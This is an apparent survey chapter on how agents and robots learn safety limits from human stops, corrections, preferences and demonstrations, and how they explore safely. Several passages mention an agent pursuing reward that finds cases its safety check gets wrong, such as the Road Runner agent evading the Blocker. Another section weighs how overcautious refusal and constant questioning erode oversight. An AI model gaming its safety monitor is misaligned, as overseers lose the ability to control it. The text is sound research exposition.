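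A stop can also be a reaction to what is about to happen. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) expresses a stop at step t as

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Phi(\xi^{0:t})\ \ge\ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$$

Here Φ is the total of each feature along a route, **w** is the vector of weights the person gives those features, ξ is the whole planned route and ξ^{0:t} is the part completed before the stop. The inequality means that the person prefers the first part alone to the whole route, so they object to the part the robot never carried out. For example, a passenger who brakes because the car is heading for a wall may have no complaint about the journey so far.

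Stopping an agent allows a comparison between its route and the beginning of that route, but no direct comparison with a different route. Stops are also infrequent, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends them only as a supplement to other feedback.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm to test two ideas about how a person's opinion of the robot's behaviour changes before they intervene. One idea was that it falls with every step until the intervention. The other was that it rises to a peak and then drops. The corrections don't show when the peak occurred, so the learner has to alternate between estimating where it was and fitting the values of the steps around it.

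The steady fall better predicted when a person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11 for the peak. The error rose to 1.14 seconds when the learner assumed that every earlier step was better than every later one, instead of comparing each step only with the next. A stop therefore seems to be better evidence of a recent decline than of a ranking of the whole run. Wang and Fitzgerald did not test whether a robot would behave better after learning these values. A steady fall is more plausible for an arm drifting towards the wrong target than for an agent that breaks the rule in a single step, such as by adding a bottle of wine to a stationery order.

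### Learning one thing from a push

Someone who pushes a robot's arm shows it which way to change. Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and their co-authors worked out how a robot can learn from this during the task, and Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the full account. In their example, a robot is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, and a person pushes the arm down. The robot bends its planned route in the direction of the push, adjusting the neighbouring points so that the route stays smooth. It then compares the features of the two routes and updates its weights:

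$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

Here ξ_r is the planned route, ξ_h is the bent one, and α sets the size of the update. The robot replans with the new weights, so it stays low after the person lets go.

A person who pushes the arm down may also tilt the cup by accident. If the push changes the height feature by 0.4 and the tilt feature by 0.1, the rule above also teaches the robot to tilt cups. The *one-at-a-time* rule assumes that the person meant to correct a single feature. It puts all features on a common scale, then updates only the weight of the one that changed most. The person can still correct several features with separate pushes.

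In a simulation, a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 steps when it updated every weight, but only 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. With a precise person, the two rules gave the same result.

The results with 12 real people were less clear. When both the height and the tilt were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the tilt alone but learned the height less accurately. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but did not significantly reduce the time people spent on corrections or the force they used. If the accidental change is the largest one, the robot learns only from that change.

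*QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, combines a person's push with a spoken comment such as "Stay away from the cones!" A language model identifies which features the comment refers to and how their weights should change. The robot then holds the other weights nearly fixed and combines the comment with the push, relying more on the comment when it is specific. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with learning from pushes alone.

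The office equivalent of a push is an edit. If the manager changes the toner's supplier from B to A but keeps the price and date, that single edit is enough to tell the three possible rules apart. An edit is less useful for finding a price limit. Cutting the order from $95 to $70 shows that the manager wanted to spend less, but the limit could be anywhere from $80 to just under $95, or there may be no limit and the manager may have found a better deal.

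A correction may also have a reason that the agent does not represent at all. Perhaps the manager refused the toner because there was already a box in the cupboard. An agent that considers only price, supplier and date will wrongly attribute the refusal to one of them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this, because the agent compares its hypotheses with each other without considering whether any of them is right. When no hypothesis explains a correction well, the agent should learn little from it.

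### Which of two runs was safer

People can often tell which of two runs was safer without being able to do the task themselves or identify the step that went wrong. Other feedback can also be treated as a comparison. For example, a correction implies that the new route is better than the old one. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains a group of reward models on all three kinds of feedback with a single loss function.

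Comparisons can also be between runs that start in different places, whereas a correction compares two routes from the same place. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that a full set of comparisons therefore leaves fewer possible rewards than a full set of corrections or stops. The proof does not show that a single comparison is more informative than a single correction.

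However, a preference ranking does not show where the limit is. If the manager prefers an $80 order to a $95 one, and a $95 order to a $200 one, the limit could still be anywhere. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) therefore collect labels with each comparison that mark each run as safe or unsafe.

Their learner gives each state-action pair a cost and adds these up, with discounting, to get a total Ĉ for each run τ. It places the limit at zero and models the answers as

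$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad P(\tau\text{ is safe})=\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)$$

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}) turns any number into a probability. The first formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to learn from comparisons. The second treats the safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit.

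This model can rank and label every run correctly and still produce a boundary that is too loose, because the constraint is soft and applies to average cost. Suppose nine runs are 1 point under the limit and one disastrous run is 20 points over it. The average is 1.1 over, which violates the constraint. If the learner estimates that the disastrous run is only 3 points over, it still ranks and labels all ten runs correctly, but its average is 0.6 under the limit, so it wrongly allows the policy. Such disasters are common in these tasks, because one collision often leads to others.

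Li and colleagues deal with this by adding a *dead zone* of width δ to the loss for the safety labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\log\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)+(1-y)\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)\right]$$

Here y is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. Training now pushes the cost of each unsafe run beyond δ instead of just above zero. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1, the upward push is 0.27 without a dead zone and 0.50 with δ = 1. The full loss is the sum of this term, the ordinary loss for the comparisons, and a third term that rewards spreading out the cost estimates. Without the third term, the agent learned more slowly and ended with less reward.

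For each task, the learner used 18,000 of its 20,000 queries before the agent started learning its policy, and the other 2,000 on the agent's own runs during training. During training, it also adjusted δ to make the predicted share of unsafe runs match the labels. The table gives average reward followed by average true cost for three simulated navigation tasks. RLSF is an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost for each state.

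| Task and cost limit | True costs known | Dead zone | Bradley–Terry only | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Pushing an object, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Pressing buttons, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

The standard model's boundary was too loose on all three tasks, and RLSF's was so tight that the agent achieved little. Measuring accuracy on individual runs would not have revealed the loose boundary, because the standard model scored 85% on the first task, against 87% for the model with the dead zone, and was slightly more accurate than that model on the button task.

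The width of the dead zone, δ, strongly affects both cost and reward. On the first task, starting with δ = 0.1 gave a cost of 27.5, over the limit of 20, while starting with δ = 2 gave a cost of 16.5 but a lower reward. The paper proves that a dead zone raises the estimated cost of disasters, but not that it raises it enough. The last 2,000 queries also mattered. Without them, the cost was over the limit on both tasks where the researchers tried leaving them out.

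These results required far more than a few examples. At ten seconds per query, a person would take about 56 hours to answer all 20,000. In the navigation tasks, a program generated the answers from the true costs, and the runs for the first 18,000 queries came from an agent that had trained with those costs. When 10% of the preference labels on the first task were wrong, the gap between the learned and true distributions of cost more than doubled, and with 30% wrong, the dead-zone method did slightly worse than the standard model.

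### What supervisors miss

Real supervisors make systematic mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm for 64 trials as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the others.

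| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the good robot and let it carry on. They suggest that people held the good robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. Except when the robot's movements disguised its target, people also intervened later with the poor robot, when about 4% of its path remained, compared with about 15% for the good one. A learner that assumes a fixed delay between a mistake and a stop would therefore attribute the stop to the wrong steps for at least one of the robots.

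Reading silence as approval is a mistake. The rates in the table imply that about a quarter of the poor robot's uncorrected runs would have been failures, compared with about 1% for the good robot. (Wang and colleagues report 4% and 7% instead, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures.) Silence is also weaker evidence when nobody is watching closely. Suppose an order is as likely to be forbidden as permitted, and the manager says nothing. The chance that it is forbidden falls from 50% to 5% if the manager catches 95% of forbidden orders, but only to 44% if the manager reads just one order in five. Approval clicks from somebody who has stopped reading the prompts are equally weak evidence.

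Supervisors' attention also varies over time. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) models supervisors who respond late, respond only some of the time, and eventually leave. A learner that ignores this may treat the silence after they leave as a long run of approvals.

Needless vetoes are harder to discover than missed violations. Somebody may notice the bill if the agent buys something forbidden, but when an over-cautious manager blocks a harmless order, nobody finds out that it would have been harmless, and the agent may avoid similar orders indefinitely. When supervisors disagree, the agent can learn a separate limit for each of them, but it should not average a strict price ceiling with a lenient one if both managers must approve every order.

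People can correct only the mistakes they notice, so an agent that learns from their corrections may keep making the others. Similarly, the Road Runner agent found a way to die that the Blocker did not recognize. The manager can look for hidden mistakes by checking a random sample of the orders that nobody questioned. If all 59 orders in a sample are faultless, the formula used for the tightest fit gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the unquestioned orders break a rule, provided that the manager would recognize a violation on a closer look.

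## Deciding how cautious to be when the boundary is uncertain

Approvals, detours and corrections are usually consistent with several boundaries. An agent would do better to keep the probability of each boundary and decide, for each action, whether the risk is worth taking than to treat the most probable boundary as the truth. Suppose the office's five purchases were random draws from what the manager allows. The most probable limit is then $80, and an agent that keeps only this guess treats a $95 order and a $500 order alike, as forbidden. But the chance that the true limit allows the $95 order is 28%, while the chance that it allows the $500 order is under 0.01%.

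### When to act and when to hold back

Let p be the probability that an act is forbidden, V the cost of doing it if it is forbidden, and H the cost of holding back if it is permitted. Acting has an expected cost of pV, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p)H. The agent should therefore act only if

$$pV<(1-p)H,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p<\frac{1}{1+V/H}$$

When the manager is available, the agent holds back by asking, and H measures how bad an unneeded question is. If a violation is 20 times as bad as an unneeded question, the agent should act only when the chance of a violation is below 1/21, or 4.8%. For the $95 toner, that chance is 72% if the purchases were random draws and 20% if they followed need, so the agent should ask in both cases.

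| Cost of a violation, relative to holding back needlessly | Act only below | Toner, if the purchases are random draws (72%) | Toner, if the purchases follow need (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 80% | Buy | Buy |
| 3 times | 25% | Hold back | Buy |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Hold back | Hold back |

The origin of the receipts changes the decision only when the ratio of the harm from a wrong purchase to the harm from going without is between about 0.4 and 4. Suppose the manager is on holiday, the printer is out of toner, and the supplier accepts returns. A wrong purchase might then do only three times as much harm as going without, so the agent needs to know how the receipts came about. At 20 to 1, it can ask about the toner without investigating the receipts.

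Under this rule, a larger H justifies a larger risk, so a big enough reward can outweigh the agent's doubt about whether an act is permitted. The rule is still more than a penalty, because 1 − p is zero when an act is certainly forbidden, and no value of H can then justify it. For the gravest harms, designers can instead set a fixed limit on the p they will accept, whatever the reward.

Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 20 independent actions, each with a 4% chance of being forbidden, has a 56% chance of breaking a rule at least once.

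### Putting a probability on every boundary

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, compute these probabilities from demonstrations. Their method, BICRL, starts with a prior probability for each possible set C of forbidden states and updates it with the expert's recorded actions:

$$P(C\mid D)\ \propto\ P(C)\prod_{t}\pi_C(a_t\mid s_t)$$

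Here D is the set of demonstrations, and π_C(a|s) is the probability that an expert who obeys C would take action a in state s. The formula multiplies the probabilities of individual steps, so the method can learn from part of a run, or even from unconnected steps.

The three-by-five grid from the first section, where the expert's detour left eight cells unvisited, is small enough that we can calculate exactly how likely each unvisited cell is to be closed. The table gives these probabilities for two priors, assuming that the expert always takes a shortest permitted path and picks at random when several tie.

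| Cell | If each cell had a 50% chance of being closed | If each cell had a 10% chance of being closed |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 58% | 32% |
| Either neighbour of the centre, in the middle row | 73% | 45% |
| Any cell in the bottom row | About 51% | 13–15% |

The detour is good evidence that at least one cell in the middle row is closed, but almost no evidence about the bottom row. Yet from the same demonstration, the greedy algorithm in the section on inferring what an expert avoids closed a bottom cell outright. The prior also matters a great deal. With a threshold of 25%, an agent with the second prior would use the bottom row and avoid the middle, while an agent with the first would avoid all eight cells.

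Eight doubtful cells give 256 possible maps, but 81 give more than 10²⁴, too many to check one by one. BICRL samples maps instead, using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. In a typical version, the learner changes the current map slightly and checks how probable the demonstrations are under the new one. It always accepts a change that makes them more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. After many steps, the share of sampled maps in which a cell is closed approximates the probability that it is closed.

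BICRL works mainly on finite sets of states, and Liu and colleagues call extending it to continuous states an open problem in their survey. Sampling is also slow, because each new map requires recalculating how the expert would behave. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) avoid that calculation by having a person sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The learner then samples which features are constraints and how large a penalty each one has.

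The decision rule needs the size of the penalty, V, as well as p. Hitting a pedestrian and brushing a tree branch are both violations, but they call for very different thresholds. An ordinary preference model learns that one run is better than another, but not by how much. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a *margin* from the better run's score before comparing the two. To give the better run a 95% chance of being preferred, the model needs a lead of 3 points with no margin and 5 points with a margin of 2. The person has to say roughly how the gaps between the groups compare, for instance that the gap between good and bad is twice the gap between bad and very bad.

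Once the agent has a distribution, it can choose a whole policy by weighing risk against average return. In a dissertation on inverse reinforcement learning, Brown derives an algorithm that does this for uncertain rewards.

### A distribution from a neural network

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to produce the distribution directly for robots with continuous positions and speeds. For each state-action pair, the network returns the two parameters of a *Beta distribution*, which describes an unknown number between 0 and 1, in this case how far the action is permitted. Beta(2, 1) and Beta(20, 10) both average 0.67, but the second is much narrower, so it represents more confidence in the same estimate.

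Training is *variational*, which means that the network looks for the best approximation within a convenient family instead of sampling the exact answer. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\phi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\phi\mid D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big]$$

where φ is the permission score, p(φ) is its prior and q is the network's approximation to the distribution of φ given the demonstrations. The first term rewards scores that explain the demonstrations. The second penalizes moving away from the prior, so it limits both how much the network forbids and how confident it becomes.

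The same paper introduced a benchmark of seven tasks. Five use simulated robots with a limit on position. The other two use traffic recorded on German highways, one with a speed limit of 40 metres per second and the other with a minimum gap of 20 metres. The researchers trained agents under the true limits and recorded their successful runs as demonstrations. Each cell below gives the share of test runs with a violation, followed by the average reward collected without a violation.

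| Task | Penalty added to the reward | Binary classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100% / 0.9 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
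| Highway speed | 14% / −19.3 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| Highway gap | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

The variational method has the best overall balance, though it is not the best on every task, and its violation rates of 24% to 59% on four of the seven tasks are far too high for a serious limit. Liu and colleagues attribute its caution to requiring the agent to satisfy every constraint it samples. That is a crude way to set caution, because the agent becomes stricter as it draws more samples, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. On the small grid with the second prior, a single sampled map closes a given bottom cell about 14% of the time, but when the agent samples ten maps, at least one closes it 78% of the time.

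When 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained violations, every method broke the limit more often. The maximum-entropy method did best, although its performance also fell sharply at 80%. On four small grids, most of the learned boundaries were too tight, even though most methods learned policies close to the expert's.

### Noise and missing data

When an agent estimates a 20% chance that the manager would refuse a $95 order, the manager may have a fixed limit that the agent does not know, or may refuse one such order in five depending on mood. Statisticians call doubt from missing data *epistemic* and doubt from noise *aleatoric*. More examples reduce epistemic doubt but not aleatoric doubt.

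Whether the doubt is about a fixed limit or about mood doesn't change the decision rule for a single order, but it matters over many orders. Suppose the agent buys 20 cartridges at $95 each. If the doubt is about a fixed limit, there is an 80% chance that all 20 are allowed and a 20% chance that none are. If the doubt is about mood, about four of the 20 will be violations. Asking a question is also much more useful when the limit is fixed, because one answer settles every later order at that price.

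Liu and colleagues' survey describes a way to separate the two, which Xu and Liu developed for constraint inference. The learner trains a network that can give several different predictions for the same case, then measures

$$I=\mathcal{H}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m\Big]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathcal{H}[p_m]$$

Here p_m is the mth prediction that a run is permitted, M is the number of predictions, and 𝓗 is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two predictions are both 50%, the total uncertainty and the average of their individual uncertainties are both 1 bit, so I is zero and the uncertainty comes from noise. If one is 1% and the other 99%, the average prediction is still 50% but each prediction is nearly certain, so I is 0.92 bits. The predictions disagree because the data did not determine whether the run is permitted. Xu and Liu then generate more runs to train on to reduce this disagreement.

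### Choosing a confidence level

Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose how sure to be that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. They again use a Beta distribution, this time for the share of people who would judge a run safe. Instead of the average, the learner uses a low value that the true share probably exceeds:

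$$P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^{*}(\tau)\big)\ge\lambda$$

Here φ(τ) is the true share for run τ, λ is the chosen confidence, and φ* is the largest value that satisfies the inequality.

The network compares each new run with every expert run and adds up fractional evidence for and against the new run being safe. With no evidence against it, a new run would score 0.68 at 90% confidence if it closely resembled five expert runs, 0.90 if it resembled twenty, and 0.98 if it resembled a hundred. The constraint therefore starts strict and loosens as expert runs accumulate.

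This also gives a rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and a target reward, and the learner infers a constraint and trains a policy under it. If the policy's reward falls short of the target, the constraint is still too tight at that confidence level, and the user collects more demonstrations. In the office example, an agent that needs to be 90% sure must stop at $80 under either reading of the receipts. If the office needs the agent to handle $100 orders, the agent needs more examples.

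Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on noisy versions of the five robot tasks and on the two highway tasks, with 50 training runs for each:

- At 70% confidence, the violation rate on the robot tasks fell below 30% everywhere except on the pendulum.
- At 80% confidence on the Walker task, it fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations.
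- With 150 demonstrations on the same task, raising the confidence from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both the violations and the reward.

In the experiments, confidence levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between violations and reward. For a simple ceiling, a confidence level of λ is appropriate when a violation is λ/(1 − λ) times as bad as holding back needlessly, so these levels suit an agent for which a violation is only 2.3 to 4 times as bad. If a violation were 20 times as bad, the agent would need a level of 95.2%, which is above the highest level tested, 90%.

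The violation rates also test the boundary only indirectly. Being 80% confident that a boundary is strict enough doesn't mean that 80% of runs will obey the true limit, because a policy can overstep a boundary that is strict enough or stay within the true limit by luck when the boundary is too loose. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee zero violations and that it assumes experts never make mistakes.

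### When the confidence itself is wrong

The decision rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A learner is *calibrated* if, among the acts to which it gives a 5% chance of being forbidden, about 5% are forbidden. Neural networks can be well calibrated on acts similar to their training examples but badly wrong about acts that are very different.

For example, suppose a simple classifier converts an order's price and delivery time into a score, and then into a probability that the order is permitted. On price alone, a $200 order scores −4, which means a 2% chance of being permitted. The classifier has also accidentally learned to add 0.1 points for each day of delivery. This hardly affects the examples, which all arrived within five days. But if the same $200 order takes 90 days, far longer than any example, it gains 9 points and the classifier becomes 99% confident that it is permitted.

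A network that returns a full distribution can fail in the same way. In the variational method, the term that pulls the distribution back towards the prior covers only state-action pairs in the data, so the training objective does not force the network to become less certain about other pairs.

To check calibration, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues used 250 permitted and 250 forbidden runs for each robot task. Their method had a smaller calibration error than the variational method on four tasks and a similar error on the pendulum. But they sorted the predictions into bins 20 percentage points wide. Predicted violation risks of 1% and 15% fall into the same bin, although a threshold of 4.8% lies between them. A designer using that threshold needs a much finer check on low-risk predictions.

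*Conformal calibration* limits the chance that the agent permits a forbidden order, even when the learner's probabilities are poor. Suppose the manager has refused 19 orders that the learner did not use in training. The learner scores each order for safety, and the agent permits a new order only if it scores higher than all 19. A new forbidden order that arises in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so its chance of ranking first and being permitted is at most 1 in 20. A poor learner makes the agent refuse more orders that the manager would allow.

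The 5% guarantee is only an average over all the sets of 19 refusals the agent might have received, and a particular set has a 38% chance of letting more than 5% of forbidden orders through. To be 95% sure of staying under 5%, the agent needs 59 refusals, the same number as for the tightest fit. The guarantee also allows the agent to let through every bottle of wine, as long as wine makes up less than 5% of forbidden orders.

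The guarantee also concerns the share of forbidden orders that the agent approves, whereas the decision rule depends on the chance that a particular order is forbidden. If half of all orders are forbidden, and the agent approves 5% of those and 10% of the permitted ones, a third of the orders it approves are forbidden.

Like the tightest fit, this approach depends on new orders arising in the same way as the old ones. The agent's own behaviour can break that condition, because an agent pursuing reward tends to find the cases its safety check gets wrong, as the Road Runner agent did in the corner of the screen.

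With approvals alone, conformal calibration can limit only how often the agent refuses permitted orders. If the agent sets aside n approved orders and permits anything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one, it will refuse at most 1/(n + 1) of permitted orders on average. For a price ceiling, this matches the average error of the tightest fit. The agent still needs some examples of refused orders to limit how many forbidden orders get through.

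### The case against blanket caution

Having the agent refuse or ask whenever it has any doubt can make it less safe, even when the probabilities are unreliable. People who cannot get their work done will go around it, perhaps by ordering on a personal card, or will give it blanket permission just to stop its questions.

People who are asked constantly stop paying attention, even if they keep answering, as the testers of Claude Code did. Suppose five orders in a hundred are forbidden, and the manager, like those testers, blocks about 5% of the forbidden orders they are asked about when questions are constant, but at least 15% when questions are rare. Asking about all hundred orders would stop 0.25 forbidden ones on average. Asking about only 20, including four of the five forbidden ones, would stop at least 0.6 on average, even though the fifth would go through without a question.

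Too strict a limit can also cause an agent to do a different kind of harm. Liu and colleagues first tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres in their highway benchmark, the larger of which matches the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front. Even an agent that knew these limits often drove off the road to keep its distance, so the researchers settled on 20 metres. In the finished benchmark, the penalty method had the fewest speed and gap violations but left the road significantly more often than the other methods.

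A defender of caution can reply that the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. A needless refusal delays an order, while a deleted database may be impossible to recover. The loss of attention is not a reason to abandon the decision rule, because it can be included in H. If each unneeded question also makes the next one less effective, H might double, and the threshold for the toner would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%, so the agent would ask less often about small purchases. For an act 10,000 times as harmful as an unneeded question, the same doubling raises the threshold only from 0.01% to 0.02%, so the agent should still ask almost every time.

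## Extending the known-safe region by trial and by asking

An agent that avoids every risky act stays within the region it already knows to be safe unless it learns more. It can learn by trying something slightly beyond its experience or by asking. Trial needs no supervisor, but the agent must be able to recover from a mistake and to tell from each result how close it came to the limit. A robot can often measure this, for example when a motor runs 12 degrees below its maximum temperature. The office agent usually can't, because an approved $80 order looks the same whether the limit is $81 or $5,000.

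### Growing the region from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which searches for a system's best setting while trying only settings that should perform above a safety threshold, h. SafeOpt starts from a *seed set* of at least one setting known to be safe. It also assumes that performance is smooth, meaning that it changes from one setting to the next no faster than a limit, L.

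Suppose the safety margin, meaning performance minus the threshold, is 1.0 at the starting point and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The margin cannot reach zero within 1.0/2 = 0.5 units, so every setting that close is safe. The agent tries a setting 0.4 units away and measures a margin of 0.6. Another 0.6/2 = 0.3 units beyond that setting must then be safe, so the safe region now extends to 0.7 units in that direction.

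If the margin really falls by 1 per unit, the true limit is at 1.0. An agent that always tests the edge of its known-safe region halves the remaining distance to the limit with each reading, moving the edge to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After seven readings, including the one at the start, the edge is within 0.01 of the limit.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt relies on the lower end of a confidence interval. If the reading of 0.6 could be wrong by 0.1, the agent counts on only 0.5, and the region extends to 0.65. In general, a new setting x′ is safe if some setting x in the safe region satisfies

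$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h$$

where ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound on performance at x and d is the distance between the two settings. The intervals come from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions that gives an estimate and an error range for every setting, tested or not. Each round has four steps:

1. Update the confidence intervals, keeping only the part of each that agrees with its earlier versions.
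2. Add every setting that satisfies the inequality to the safe region.
3. Within the region, find the settings that might be the best, and those that might enlarge the region if they turned out as well as their intervals allow.
4. Try the most uncertain of these settings.

A simpler rule, which always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound, did worse in simulations. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the region that it needed to try before it could reach better ones.

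Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually comes within ε of the best setting it can safely reach. They also tested it on film recommendations, counting a film as safe if the viewer would rate it at or above the average. For a viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all met the threshold, while an ordinary optimizer's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. Across viewers, SafeOpt very rarely recommended an unsafe film. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the algorithm to flying robots, starting from controller settings known to be safe.

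### Wrong slopes and unsafe gaps

These guarantees fail if L is too small. Suppose the margin is 1 at the start and can change by 4 per unit of distance, but the agent assumes L = 2. It treats everything within 0.5 units of the start as safe, although the margin could reach zero at 0.25 units.

High margin readings can even lead the agent to extend its region too far. Suppose the margin stays at 1.0 for the first 0.3 units and then falls by 4 per unit. A trial at 0.3 returns a margin of 1.0, so the agent extends its region to 0.8. But the margin reaches zero at 0.55, and at 0.8 it is −1.0. None of the readings taken before the violation would have shown that the assumed slope was wrong.

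Setting L too high is safe but slows the agent's progress. If the margin falls by 1 per unit and the agent assumes 4, each reading closes only a quarter of the remaining distance, so the agent needs 17 readings instead of seven to come within 0.01 of the limit. In their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues could estimate L from functions drawn from the same model as the test problems, but a user with a real system doesn't have such functions. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* calls this kind of setting an extra "critical hyperparameter" in most current methods. SafeOpt can also run without L, using only the confidence intervals, but the Gaussian process has its own smoothness setting, which can also be wrong.

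Even with the right L, the agent may never find some permitted actions. Suppose the office allows card purchases up to $100 and formal purchase orders above $500, but nothing in between. As the agent approaches $100, the margin shrinks to zero, so no reading below $100 can show that anything above it is safe. The agent may find a safe route around such a gap if its choices vary in several ways, but it will never cross the gap if they vary only in price. Asking "Are orders above $500 allowed?" would give it the answer directly.

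### Being able to get back

In SafeOpt, one trial has no effect on the next. In most tasks, however, each action changes the agent's situation, and a safe step can lead somewhere the agent can't leave. Suppose a supplier offers the toner for $60 to customers who also take a $40 monthly subscription that they can't cancel for a year. The first payment may be within the limit, but the order commits the office to another $480. Similarly, a robot may roll down a ramp undamaged but be stuck at the bottom because the ramp is too steep for it to climb.

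A sequential agent should therefore add a state to its safe region only if it can both reach that state and return from it through safe states. The second condition is called *returnability*. On a small map, the agent can check both conditions by searching forwards from its starting point for states it can reach and backwards for states it can return from, then keeping the states found by both searches. It repeats the searches whenever it discovers a new safe move, because that move may add more states. A strict version of returnability would rule out buying anything, because the agent does not get back the money it spends, so a practical version requires only that the agent can return to some state where its usual options are still open.

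Sui and colleagues describe an approach by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) that allows only policies that can, with high probability, recover from any state they visit. But such a policy does not always exist, the algorithms are much more complex, and exploration is not guaranteed to converge.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

A robot with continuous positions and speeds can't list its states, so it may use a *safety critic*, a neural network that predicts how much cost will follow an action. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine a critic with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded runs. The cautious policy earns little reward but stays within the cost budget. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent take its own action a in state s only if

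$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s,a)<d$$

where c is the cost so far, d is the budget, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then handing over to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already used 10. Ignoring the discount factor γ, an action with a predicted cost of 12 can go ahead, but for one with a predicted cost of 18 the cautious policy takes over. The critic raises its estimate wherever several learned models of the robot's movement disagree, so unfamiliar actions look more expensive.

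The agent practises inside its learned model. A practice run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then gets the modest reward that policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid a takeover if it can safely do better. It also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states. As the uncertainty falls, the critic's estimates fall too, which allows the agent to do more.

In five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the training simulator's, even the highest cost recorded during training was within the budget. A real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around three tyres, also stayed within its budget across five training runs and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward. But the simulated costs are averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget. The guarantee also covers only expected cost and assumes that the cautious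 policy is safe. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder cases to future work: limits that must hold in particular states, and agents that nobody resets between runs.

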